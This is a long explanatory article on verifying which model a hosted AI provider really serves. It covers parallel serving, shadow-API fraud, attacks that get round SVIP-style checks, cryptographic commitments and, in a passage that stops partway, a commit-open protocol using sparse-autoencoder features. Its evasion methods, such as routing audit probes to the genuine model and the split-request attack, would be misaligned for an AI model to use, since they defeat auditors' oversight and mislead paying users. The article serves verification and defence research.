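# Committing before the challenge: can it stop a hosted AI provider from showing auditors one model and serving users another?

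## What is parallel serving, and why does a check made after the answer miss it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one through a company, the provider, that runs the model on its own machines and sells access, usually via an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a model's name and a text prompt, and receives text in return. Large models cost much more to run than small ones, so a dishonest provider can save money by billing for the model it advertises while using a cheaper one to generate the answers.

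Researchers have proposed many ways for a verifier, either a user or an auditor, to check which model a provider is running. In parallel serving, the provider evades these checks by answering ordinary users from a cheaper model, M', and the verifier's checks from the advertised model, M. Cryptographers have long faced provers who adapt to the question. Their remedy, called a commitment, is to make the prover fix its evidence before anyone draws the question. Several recent protocols for checking hosted models rely on commitments.

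### How a hosted model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), each hidden state has 8,192 entries. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, makes the choice more predictable when T is low and more varied when T is high. The serving software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

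Producing an answer in this way is called decoding. It is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer of 400 tokens takes about 400 passes through the network, one after another. When a text already exists, the model can process all its positions in a single parallel pass, which yields hidden states and logits for every position. Engineers call this pass prefill because the server uses it to process the prompt before the answer begins. Running M over a finished text therefore takes far less computing time per token than generating the text with M, and much of the difficulty with verification comes from that difference.

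Users see almost nothing of this machinery. A commercial API returns the text, some metadata such as token counts, and in some cases the log-probabilities of the twenty or so most likely tokens at each position. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes what a provider can do without users seeing it. The provider can run a smaller model, an older release, or a quantised copy of M, which stores its weights at lower numerical precision. It can also use the substitute for only a random subset of requests. A 7-billion-parameter model needs to store and compute with only a tenth as many weights as a 70-billion-parameter one, but the customer still pays the larger model's price.

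### Does it happen?

The clearest evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs", grey-market resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 at a discount and in regions that the official services exclude. The study found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints, each an address offering one named model, on three of the services. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed, and three more differed widely from the official model. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API, while the models sold under that name through the three shadow APIs each scored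 about 37%.

A fingerprint is probabilistic evidence, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat it that way. A match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, and a fall in accuracy shows that something differs without identifying the difference. They also warn that a pass applies only to the period of measurement, because nobody outside the service can see whether it changes models afterwards.

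The evidence is less clear for more established providers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced output statistically incompatible with the published weights. Bruckner's own survey used OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, to compare 34 pairs of providers serving nominally the same model. Ten of these pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of *different* models did. New weights, permitted quantisation or a caching layer could each explain such a gap innocently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) flagged 14 of 15 same-model pairs and attributed the differences to quantisation and to kernels, the low-level code that runs on the graphics chips. Deviation from a reference is thus common, and fraud is one of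 several causes. The figures establish that substitution occurs in the resale market, but not how often larger providers do it on purpose.

### Tests on the returned text

All of these measurements use only the returned text, and such black-box tests have become cheap to run. In Bruckner's, the auditor asks many times for a random number between 1 and 100, along with similar one-word questions. Models are bad at picking randomly, and their biases differ: Llama 3.3 favours 53, Claude Sonnet 5 favours 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 tries. The auditor then compares the spread of answers at the suspect endpoint with the spread at a trusted one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a significance test that takes five questions and 250 requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prompts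 instead, and runs M over each returned text in one forward pass. The method first fits a single temperature to the whole batch, to absorb harmless differences in how honest providers configure a model. For every token, it then takes the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability M gave to that token, and subtracts the expected surprisal. It adds up these differences for each response, divides by the standard deviation, and counts the responses that score above 3. When a substitute wrote one response in ten, 200 requests were enough to detect it in at least 69% of simulated audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting tested. The method almost never detected one deployment of M's own previous release when it gave long answers.

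These tests work only if the provider does not recognise them. In Miao and colleagues' threat model, a relay inspects each prompt and sends suspected probes to the advertised model, so the share of substituted answers differs between audited traffic and everyone else's. Cai and colleagues describe the same evasion for benchmark questions. Mei and colleagues' statistical analysis rules out this evasion by assuming that the provider substitutes with a fixed probability regardless of the prompt. Auditors of shadow APIs did not contact the resellers during the audit because they feared the endpoints would change.

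The auditor's best response is to make probes look like ordinary user requests. Bruckner draws probes from an open-ended family of everyday questions, which no filter can list in advance, but the experiment that would show whether the fingerprint survives rewording has not been done yet. Mei and colleagues' prompts include real user conversations, which a provider would struggle to pick out by their content. Even with a good disguise, the auditor gets a verdict on the endpoint over some hundreds of requests, which is little evidence of which model produced any one answer.

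### The order of events

To get evidence about a single computation, a verifier can ask the provider for something from inside the model, such as hidden states, which are much more distinctive than wording. But the provider needs no filter to tell this request from an ordinary one, such as a request for a cover letter. If the verifier asks after the provider has answered, the following can happen.

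1. A user sends a prompt to an endpoint that advertises M.
2. The provider runs M' on the prompt.
3. The user receives the text that M' generated, and pays for M.
4. The verifier sends a check, for instance a demand for M's hidden states on that prompt.
5. The provider runs M on the prompt and returns the hidden states.
6. The verifier compares them with what M should produce, finds that they fit, and accepts.

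Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, calls this the parallel-serve side-channel. The hidden states at step 5 really are M's, so the verifier can correctly conclude that the provider is able to run M. But this doesn't show that the provider ran M at step 2, because it can still choose which model to run when the check arrives, and nothing it handed over at step 3 restricts that choice.

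More checks of the same kind do not help. Suppose that evidence from M passes a check with probability p₁ and evidence from M' passes with a lower probability p₀. A verifier who averages over many independent checks can then distinguish an honest provider from one whose evidence comes from M', and the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of checks. But a provider that serves in parallel always takes its evidence from M, so it passes each check with probability p₁, the same as an honest provider, however many checks the verifier runs.

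Parallel serving is also cheap. Suppose an ordinary request costs c on M and c' on M', and the verifier checks a fraction q of all requests, with each check requiring one more run of M. Honest service costs c per request, while parallel serving costs c' + qc, plus the cost of keeping M ready. If M' costs a tenth as much as M and the verifier checks one request in a hundred, the running cost of parallel serving is 11% of the running cost of honest service. If the check is only text, a reseller doesn't even need to have M, because it can forward the check to the official service.

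### SVIP: evidence that arrives with the answer

An obvious improvement is to demand the evidence with every answer. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed such a protocol for marketplaces where individuals and small firms rent out spare computing power to run open models. They looked beyond the text because a classifier they trained on 90,000 prompts to recognise Llama-2-13B's output wrongly rejected 36.1% of that model's texts and accepted 58.9% of texts from smaller models. A full cryptographic proof of the computation was too slow, taking more than 800 seconds for one prompt.

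In the simplest version of the protocol, the provider runs M on the prompt x and collects the last-layer hidden states h(x), one for each token of the prompt. A small network g compresses them into a single vector z(x) of about a thousand numbers, or about four kilobytes, which the provider returns along with the answer. The user feeds z(x) to another small network, f, trained to predict a label that the user can also work out directly from the prompt, such as which of 100 common tokens occur in it. This prediction is called the proxy task, and the label is used only to check the hidden states. The platform that runs the marketplace trains g and f on hidden states from M only, so the prediction tends to be right when the hidden states are M's and wrong when they come from another model.

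The label changes with the prompt x so that hidden states saved from earlier prompts fail the check. If the user checked only that the hidden states looked like M's, a provider could store a few genuine ones and send them with every answer.

But a provider can beat this simple version without running any language model. It knows f and can compute the correct label from the prompt, so it starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step until f maps it to that label. Sun and colleagues call this direct vector optimisation. In their test, with Llama-2-13B as M and 10,000 held-out prompts, 100 steps of adjustment produced a passing vector in 99.90% of cases.

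The full protocol therefore adds a secret. The platform gives the user a string s of 48 bits and gives the provider only t(s), a vector that the platform computes from s with a network it keeps to itself. The provider places t(s) in front of the hidden states before it runs g, which gives

z(x) = g(t(s) ⊕ h(x)),

where ⊕ means joining end to end. The label y(x, s) now depends on the prompt and the secret together and is itself a vector, of 128 numbers. The user accepts if the distance between f(z(x)) and y(x, s) is below a threshold η. A provider that does not know s does not know which label to aim for, so direct vector optimisation has no target. Guessing a secret is of little use: for Llama-2-13B, a guess leads to an acceptable label about 0.53% of the time.

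Sun and colleagues count a false negative when an honest provider fails the check and a false positive when a substitute passes it. Readers who think of the check as an alarm will expect the reverse. They set η so that roughly 5% of honest vectors fail. On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, with every prompt cut or padded to 48 tokens, false negatives averaged 3.49% over five advertised models of 13 to 70 billion parameters. False positives stayed below 3% for six substitutes of up to about 7 billion parameters. Both rates rose on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. With short factual questions, an honest provider of Llama-3.1-70B failed 13.18% of the time and one of Falcon-40B 15.98%. With toxic prompts, as many as 6.47% of one substitute's vectors passed as Llama-3.1-70B's. Repeating the check can make errors of this size rare. If it is wrong on less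 than 5% of queries in either direction, a verdict over 30 independent queries is wrong less than once in a hundred thousand times.

Sun and colleagues simulated cheating by running g on hidden states from the substitute, so their false positive rate covers only a provider that gets both the text and the vector from M'.

### What SVIP's security analysis leaves out

Besides direct vector optimisation, Sun and colleagues analyse two main attacks on the full protocol. In the adapter attack, the provider trains a small network to convert the hidden states of M' into imitations of M's. The training requires genuine vectors produced under the same secret. The attack's success rate stayed below 50% with up to 400 sample prompts against Llama-2-13B, and with up to 600 or 800 against Llama-3.1-70B, depending on the substitute. In the secret recovery attack, the provider poses as a user, collects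 pairs of s and t(s), and trains a network to compute the secret from its embedding. The network recovered nothing with 10,000 pairs, between 12.4% and 40.1% of unseen secrets with 200,000, and between 59.9% and 92.3% with a million. To defend against both attacks, the platform issues a new secret after every 400 to 600 queries and retrains the whole protocol after 200,000 secrets, which allows 80 to 120 million queries between retrainings.

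Each of these attacks is an attempt to produce a passing vector without running M on the prompt. The analysis does not cover a provider that honestly runs M on the prompt and then uses M' to generate the answer.

SVIP does not prevent this. The vector z(x) comes from the hidden states of the prompt alone, and the acceptance rule uses the prompt, the secret and the vector but not the generated text. A user could therefore replace the answer with any other text and the check would give the same result. Sun and colleagues come close to identifying this problem in two places. They stress that the vector is computed separately from the answer, to show that the protocol cannot harm the answer's quality, but this separation also lets the provider generate the answer with a different model. They also suggest, as future work, representations that cover the prompt and completion together, which might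 add security "under certain threat models".

A provider can cheat the published protocol by prefilling every prompt on M, computing a genuine vector, and then generating the text on M'. Sun and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the definition of z(x) that the vector passes as often as an honest provider's, because it is the same vector. The reassuring calculation for 30 queries therefore fails, since it assumes that a cheating provider's vectors pass less often.

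The provider's savings depend on the request. Prefilling the prompt on M takes an amount of compute p, and decoding the answer there takes d. Honest service therefore takes p + d, ignoring g, which takes about two thousandths of a second. The split takes p plus the compute for the full request on M', so it saves compute whenever M' can handle the entire request with less than d. The savings can be large when a short question gets a long answer, because d is then nearly all of p + d. They are small at best for a one-word verdict on a long document, where d is only a small part of the total.

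Liu's critique describes a different protocol from the SVIP in the February 2026 version of Sun and colleagues' paper, which first appeared in 2024. In Liu's description, the provider returns a secret linear projection of a hidden state on demand, after service. Parallel serving defeats that kind of check by the six steps above, and M can stay idle until a probe arrives. In Sun and colleagues' protocol, the provider returns the vector with each answer, so there is no later probe to wait for. Their g is a four-layer transformer, not a linear map, and the secret's embedding is one of its inputs. They had noticed the danger of separate tests, and rejected benchmark questions as a check because a provider can recognise them and route them to the right model.

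Direct vector optimisation thus defeats SVIP without the secret. Plain parallel serving defeats the probe-afterwards protocol that Liu models. Eleven attackers evade this same protocol in Liu's comparison with a "commit-open" scheme, where the provider commits to its evidence before the verifier chooses what to open. The split request defeats the published SVIP, which includes the secret. Bundling the evidence with the answer forces the provider to run M over every prompt instead of only the checked ones, but the evidence still concerns the prompt rather than the answer the customer is paying for.

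### Catching the switch itself

An auditor might try to catch a provider that changes models when it notices a check. *Trust from afar* (2026) treats challenge and response as a hypothesis test, and examines how many queries an auditor with a trusted reference copy needs to detect a fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive or backdoored variant. Its benchmark is built around GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One variant, a responder that switches between models, defeats challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposes it.

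The choice of challenges mattered more than the kind of tampering. A backdoored model, one with hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, passed every ordinary set of challenges but failed on the first query when the probes took the trigger into account. Varied challenges therefore help when the auditor has kinds that the provider's rule for spotting checks doesn't cover. They help much less when the check is a request for internal evidence or comes from an account the provider knows is the auditor's, because the provider can then switch models without looking at the content of the challenge. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching at audit time. It proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly which reveals nothing else about it, to bind each response to a model the provider has committed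 to.

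## How does committing before the challenge stop a cheater in cryptography?

The problem behind parallel serving is that a prover can pick its evidence after seeing the check. Cryptographers faced the same problem in a much smaller setting more than forty years ago.

### Flipping a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a couple, Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. Whoever speaks second can cheat. If Bob calls heads before Alice flips, she can say it landed tails whatever the result, because Bob can't see the coin. If Alice announces the result first, Bob can call the winning side.

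Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, explain the way out with a locked box:

1. Alice picks a random bit, 0 or 1, writes it down, locks it in a box and sends the box to Bob.
2. Bob, who cannot see inside, picks a random bit of his own and tells Alice.
3. Alice sends the key, and Bob reads her bit.
4. The result is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ.

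Alice can't change her bit after hearing Bob's because Bob has the box, and Bob can't learn Alice's bit before choosing his own because he doesn't have the key. If either of them picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

Over a telephone line, arithmetic has to replace the box. In Blum's protocol, Alice picks a number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether x has a certain property, such as being even. Alice then reveals x, and Bob computes f(x) himself to check that she hasn't changed it. Blum chose a function that gives the same output for an input with the property and an input without it, so Bob can't tell from the output which kind Alice picked. To cheat, Alice would have to find an input of the other kind with the same output, and in Blum's construction this would also give her the prime factors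 of a 160-digit number. Blum judged that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not find those factors in five years.

Alice learns the outcome before Bob does, so she can hang up if she loses. Blum dealt with this outside the mathematics by having both parties sign their messages, so that a judge who sees them can force the loser to finish.

### Binding and hiding

Cryptographers call the locked box a commitment. In the notation of *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (Rotem, 2023), the committer takes a message m and a random string r and sends c = Commit(m; r). To open the commitment, the committer reveals m and r, and the receiver recomputes Commit(m; r) and checks that it equals c. Without the random string, a receiver who knew the message was either 0 or 1 could compute both commitments and see which one matched c.

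A commitment scheme has to do well in two games, each played against an adversary who is trying to break it.

In the binding game, the adversary tries to produce a single commitment c with two valid openings, (m₀, r₀) and (m₁, r₁), where m₀ and m₁ are different messages. The scheme is binding if every efficient adversary succeeds with only negligible probability.

In the hiding game, the adversary names any two messages. A referee picks one with a secret coin flip, commits to it and shows the adversary the commitment. The adversary then guesses which message the referee chose. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the scheme is hiding if no efficient adversary can do better by more than a negligible amount. The test is strict because the commitment must give essentially no help even to someone who already knows the message is one of two.

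"Efficient" and "negligible" have technical meanings here. Each scheme has a security parameter λ, such as the length in bits of its keys or random strings. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed power of λ, it eventually falls below 1 divided by that power as λ grows. Damgård and Nielsen warn that these definitions describe what happens for large λ, and that a scheme can satisfy them and still be easy to break at the size someone actually uses. For example, mathematicians have since factored numbers as long as Blum's 160-digit ones.

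In practice, engineers usually build commitments from a cryptographic hash function H, such as SHA-3, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The commitment is c = H(m, r). Rotem proves that this is binding and hiding if H behaves like a function chosen completely at random. An adversary who evaluates H at most q times, with random strings and outputs of λ bits, wins the hiding game with probability at most

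1/2 + q/(2^λ − q),

and the binding game with probability at most

(q² + 1)/2^λ.

The square appears because an adversary looking for two inputs with the same output can compare each new output with all the earlier ones. With λ = 256 and 2^80 evaluations, about a million billion billion, the chance of breaking binding is still only about 1 in 2^96. However, the proof assumes that the hash function is random, and no real hash function is. Rotem notes that some artificial schemes are secure under this assumption but insecure with every actual hash function.

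### Why one of the guarantees must depend on computing power

A hash is shorter than many of the messages it can commit to, so different messages with the same hash must exist. Binding therefore only means that nobody can find them. Cryptographers call such a guarantee computational, because an adversary with enough computing power could break it. A statistical guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, except with negligible probability, and a perfect guarantee holds without that exception.

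Either hiding or binding can be unconditional in this way, but Damgård and Nielsen argue that two parties exchanging messages cannot have both. Suppose the committer has sent c, a commitment to 0. If no random string r′ satisfies Commit(1; r′) = c, a receiver with unlimited time could try every string, find that none fits and conclude that the message is 0, which breaks hiding. If such a string does exist, a committer with unlimited time could find it and open c as 1, which breaks binding. The argument assumes that each party sees everything the other sends, and it does not apply when the channel is noisy or when many parties share the work.

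A small example of how this works uses the remainders left after dividing powers of 2 by 23. We will use these numbers again below.

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

After exponent 11 the list repeats, so adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent doesn't change the remainder. For instance, exponent 31 gives the same remainder as exponent 9. Computing the remainder from the exponent is quick even for enormous numbers. Cryptographers assume that finding the exponent from the remainder, called computing a discrete logarithm, is infeasible once the numbers are large enough. Here it is trivial because the table has only eleven entries.

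Rotem's notes describe a scheme by Pedersen that uses this arithmetic. The public values are g = 2 and h = 13. To commit to a number x between 0 and 10, the committer picks a random r in the same range and sends the remainder of gʳ · hˣ. For x = 3 and r = 5, the two factors reduce to 9 and 12, and their product, 108, leaves a remainder of 16. Every other x also has exactly one r that gives 16, so the receiver learns nothing about x, however powerful its computer. This property is called perfect hiding.

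Binding depends on the committer not knowing that 13 is 2⁷. A committer who knows this can open the same 16 as a commitment to x = 4 with r = 9, because the factors become 6 and 18, which again multiply to 108. So the receiver, or someone both sides trust, has to generate h.

### Checking a long claim by opening a small part

In the coin flip, Alice opens everything she committed to. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's 1991 paper, *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, uses commitments to check a claim about a large body of data while opening only a tiny part of it. Its example uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A proper three-colouring gives every point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. A prover claims to have such a colouring of the graph and wants to convince a verifier without revealing it.

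Suppose the graph is a wheel, with a hub, five points around the rim, five spokes and five rim edges. It has no proper three-colouring, because the hub uses up one colour and the other two cannot alternate around a ring of five points. A dishonest prover can give different colours to the two ends of at most nine of the ten edges, so at least one edge will always have the same colour at both ends.

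If the verifier simply asked for the colours at the ends of one edge, the prover could reply "red and blue" whichever edge it was. It would pass every time without having a colouring at all, much as a provider serving in parallel produces M's hidden states only when someone asks for them. Goldreich and colleagues prevent this by running each round in the following order:

1. The prover shuffles the names of the three colours at random, so that red might become green throughout. It then commits to the colour of every point separately and sends all the commitments.
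2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier checks both openings and rejects if either is invalid or if the two colours match.

The dishonest prover now has to settle on all six colours before it knows which edge the verifier will pick. At least one of the ten edges is bad, so the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/10. Moving the bad edge in the next round doesn't help, because the verifier makes a fresh random choice each time. The chance of surviving 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For a graph with m edges, Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, which brings that chance below e⁻ᵐ.

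The proof that cheating fails relies on the commitments being binding. In the digital version of the protocol, the prover encrypts the colours, and each encrypted colour can be decrypted in only one way, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change a colour after seeing which edge the verifier chose. The verifier's choice must also be unpredictable. If the prover knew the edge in advance, it could pass the check by giving that edge's two ends different colours, whatever colours it used elsewhere.

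Hiding and the shuffling of colours protect an honest prover. If the colour names stayed the same, the verifier could assemble the full colouring edge by edge over many rounds. With a fresh shuffle, it sees only two different random colours each time. Goldreich and colleagues prove that the verifier learns nothing more by describing a program, called the simulator, that imitates the conversation without a colouring. The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will choose, commits to different colours at its ends and fills the other commitments with zeros. If the guess is right, the simulator keeps the round; otherwise it discards the round and tries again. Hiding prevents the verifier from detecting the zeros and letting them influence its choice, so about one attempt in m succeeds.

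The three-colouring proof is therefore zero-knowledge. The simulator also shows that a recording of the conversation is not evidence for an outsider, since someone without a colouring could have produced a recording just like it. The verifier is convinced because it knows it chose each edge after receiving the commitments.

### Schnorr's protocol, with small numbers

In the three-colouring proof, a single round catches a cheater only one time in ten. *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) gives a protocol in which one round is enough. It lets a smart card prove that it knows a secret number without revealing it.

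The table of powers above provides a toy version. The modulus is p = 23, the base is g = 2, and exponents repeat after q = 11. The prover's secret is w = 7, and its public key is h = 13, the remainder of 2⁷. In the form given by Damgård (2010), in *On Σ-protocols*, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover picks a random exponent r and sends the commitment a = gʳ mod p.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e.
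3. The prover sends the response z = r + ew mod q.
4. The verifier accepts if gᶻ = a · hᵉ mod p.

Suppose the prover picks r = 3, so its commitment is 8. The verifier sends the challenge 4. The prover computes 3 + 4 · 7 = 31, subtracts 11 twice and responds with 9. The verifier then checks that 2⁹ and 8 · 13⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. 2⁹ leaves 6. 13⁴ leaves 18, and 8 · 18 = 144 also leaves 6, so the verifier accepts. The two remainders always match when the prover is honest, because g raised to the power r + ew is gʳ times (gʷ)ᵉ.

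The commitment fixes r, since 3 is the only exponent in the table that gives 8. The prover therefore can't pick a more convenient r after seeing the challenge. In the response, r also disguises the secret w, because to someone who doesn't know r, any w is consistent with a response of 9.

Now take a forger who doesn't know the secret but knows in advance that the challenge will be 4. The forger starts at the end. It picks a response, say 5, and looks for a commitment that makes the final check come out right:

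a = g⁵ / h⁴ mod 23 = 9 / 18 mod 23.

In this arithmetic, dividing by 18 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 18 · 9 = 162 leaves 1. The commitment is therefore 9 · 9 = 81, which leaves 12. The forger sends 12, receives the expected challenge and responds with 5. The verifier accepts because 2⁵ = 32 and 12 · 18 = 216 both leave 9.

| | Honest prover | Forger who knows the challenge |
|---|---|---|
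| Before sending anything | picks r = 3, computes commitment 8 | picks response 5, computes commitment 12 |
| On receiving challenge 4 | computes response 9 from the secret 7 | sends response 5, ready since the start |
| Verifier's check | 6 = 6 | 9 = 9 |

Both runs pass the same test, and the forger's three numbers show no sign of the forgery. Schnorr calls such a forgery a "crooked proof". The forger passed only because it knew the challenge before committing.

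If the challenge had been 1 instead, the forger would already have sent 12 and would have needed a z for which 2ᶻ leaves the same remainder as 12 · 13, which is 18. The table gives z = 6, but with numbers of realistic size there is no such table, and the forger cannot find z. It can still guess the challenge in advance. When the verifier draws t random bits, the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵗ. In the toy version t is 3, since the protocol needs 2ᵗ to be smaller than q, and the forger succeeds one time in eight. Schnorr recommended at least 40 bits for identification, which reduces the chance to about one in a trillion.

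A cleverer forger might hope to prepare a commitment that works for several challenges, but any prover able to do that already has the secret. Take the commitment 8 again. The response to challenge 4 is 9, and the response to challenge 1 is 10. Since both pass the check,

2⁹ = 8 · 13⁴ and 2¹⁰ = 8 · 13¹ (mod 23).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the commitment and leaves 2⁻¹ = 13³. Since 13 is 2ʷ, the exponents must satisfy −1 = 3w mod 11. Multiplying both sides by 4 gives −4 = 12w mod 11. Modulo 11, −4 is the same as 7 and 12w is the same as w, so the secret w is 7.

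Damgård calls this property special soundness: from any two accepted conversations with the same commitment and different challenges, anyone can efficiently compute the secret. A prover who can't compute the secret can therefore answer at most one challenge per commitment, and succeeds only if the verifier picks that one. For the same reason, even an honest prover, such as a smart card, must not use the same r twice, because anyone who sees both responses can compute its secret.

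Once the commitment is fixed, a prover without the secret can answer at most one challenge, and the verifier draws from a very large number of them. If that prover sees the challenge before committing, it needs only a few multiplications to compute a commitment that lets it answer.

### One short value for a long list

The wheel needed six commitments, one for each point. A record of a language model's internal values can contain millions of numbers, and sending a separate commitment for each would be wasteful. A Merkle tree replaces all those commitments with a single hash.

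Take a list of four entries, d₁ to d₄. The committer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

- L₁ = H(d₁), L₂ = H(d₂), L₃ = H(d₃), L₄ = H(d₄)
- A = H(L₁, L₂) and B = H(L₃, L₄)
- R = H(A, B)

The committer sends only R, the Merkle root. If the verifier later asks for the third entry, the committer sends d₃ together with L₄ and A. The verifier hashes d₃ to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get B, combines A with B, and checks that the result is R. The verifier never sees the other three entries.

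DI Management's *Merkle Tree* works through the same procedure for eight entries, where the verifier needs three extra hashes. Each doubling of the list adds one more, so for a list of about a million entries the verifier needs twenty, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

The root is binding because changing an entry after committing would require a hash collision. If a committer could open the third position both as d₃ and as some other value, both openings would end at the same R, so two different inputs must have produced the same hash somewhere on the way up. A good hash function makes finding such a collision infeasible. The root also fixes the order of the entries, because the verifier places A on the left and B on the right when it computes R, so the committer can't pass off the third entry as the first.

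The tree as described doesn't hide its entries well. When the committer opens d₃, it also reveals L₄, and if d₄ has only a few possible values, the verifier can hash each of them and see which one gives L₄. Adding a fresh random string to each entry before hashing prevents this, as it does for a single commitment.

With a Merkle root, the prover in the three-colouring proof can commit to a colouring of a graph with a million points by sending one hash in each round, then open two entries. The root doesn't show whether the entries are correct, because a prover can also commit to a list of made-up numbers, so the verifier still needs a way to check the opened entries.

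### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The protocols described so far need the verifier to be present to draw the challenge. In *How To Prove Yourself*, presented in 1986, Fiat and Shamir called the verifier's part in such a protocol "passive but crucial". The random bits it sends contain no information and matter only because the prover can't predict them. Fiat and Shamir therefore let the prover compute the challenge itself by applying a public pseudorandom function to its own commitments.

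Schnorr turns the identification protocol into a digital signature in the same way. To sign a message m, the prover picks r, computes the commitment a, uses H(a, m) as the challenge e, and computes the response z as before. The signature is e and z. Anyone can rebuild the commitment as gᶻ / hᵉ mod p and check that hashing it with the message gives e.

The prover must still choose the commitment a before it learns the challenge, because the challenge is the hash H(a, m), and changing a changes the hash unpredictably. A forger can still work backwards from challenge 4 and response 5 to get the commitment 12, but the forgery works only if the hash of 12 and the message happens to be 4. The forger can keep trying in private until an attempt succeeds, which is called grinding, so Fiat and Shamir raised the length of the challenge from 20 bits to at least 72.

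In exchange, the proof becomes a single message that anyone can check at any time. Fiat and Shamir point out that the verifier in an interactive identification protocol can invent a convincing transcript by choosing both the questions and the answers. The verifier can't do this when the hash chooses the questions, so the proof can also serve as evidence for a judge who wasn't there.

### What an accepted proof establishes

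Damgård and Nielsen define the guarantee, called soundness, to mean that no strategy available to the prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than negligible probability. In the three-colouring proof, a verifier who accepts after all the rounds can therefore be confident that the graph has a proper three-colouring. Where commitments are only computationally binding, the guarantee covers only provers with realistic computing power.

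Schnorr's protocol needs a different definition because some exponent always leads to the public key 13, and the verifier needs to establish whether the prover knows it. Damgård says that a machine knows something if one can use the machine to compute it efficiently, so there is no need to look inside the prover's memory. To extract the secret, one runs the prover until it has sent its commitment, gives it one challenge, then rewinds it to the moment after the commitment and gives it another. Two correct responses reveal the secret, as they did with 9 and 10. Damgård proves that this works for any prover that convinces the verifier with a probability ε greater than 2⁻ᵗ. The expected time to extract the secret is at most 1/(ε − 2⁻ᵗ) multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length, so the limit is lower for provers that are more likely to convince the verifier.

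Both guarantees cover a claim and the messages between one prover and one verifier, but not where the prover's data came from. The prover could have bought its colouring, or computed it a year earlier on a rented machine. In Schnorr's protocol, it could even relay each message to a friend who holds the secret 7. The verifier would see a flawless run, and Damgård's theorem would still be true, because the theorem treats everything the verifier communicates with as a single prover.

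The definitions also place no limits on what the prover sends to anyone else. When a provider commits to hidden states and later opens some of them correctly, the verifier learns that the provider had fixed those values before the challenge. If the verifier can also test the values, it learns that they have whatever property the test checks. It doesn't learn which machine computed them, or whether the customer's text came from the same model.

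## How does the commit-open protocol for hosted models work, and what did its tests show?

In the three-colouring proof, the prover commits to every colour before the verifier picks an edge. Liu's commit-open protocol applies the same order to a hosted model. The provider commits to a record of the model's internal values when it returns an answer. The verifier then chooses which parts of the record to open and judges how closely those values resemble M's. The formulas and results below come from the first version of the paper, dated 21 April 2026.

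### Turning a hidden state into features

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, so researchers often translate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the hidden states of one particular model. Its first layer, the encoder, turns a hidden state x into a list of activations f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each of a large number of features. Its second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum:

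x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learns in training, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt hidden state and the total size of the activations, so almost all the activations are zero for any one token. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, explains that a sparse autoencoder's list can be longer than the input, as long as few of its entries are nonzero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, a small set of active features approximately accounts for the model's activations at each token.

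The largest model in Liu's tests, Gemma-2-9B, has hidden states with 3,584 entries. Its SAE has 131,072 features, of which 114 are active on average. At each position, the protocol records only the 32 most active features and how strongly each is active. A different model processing the same text would produce different hidden states, so the 32 features should also differ.

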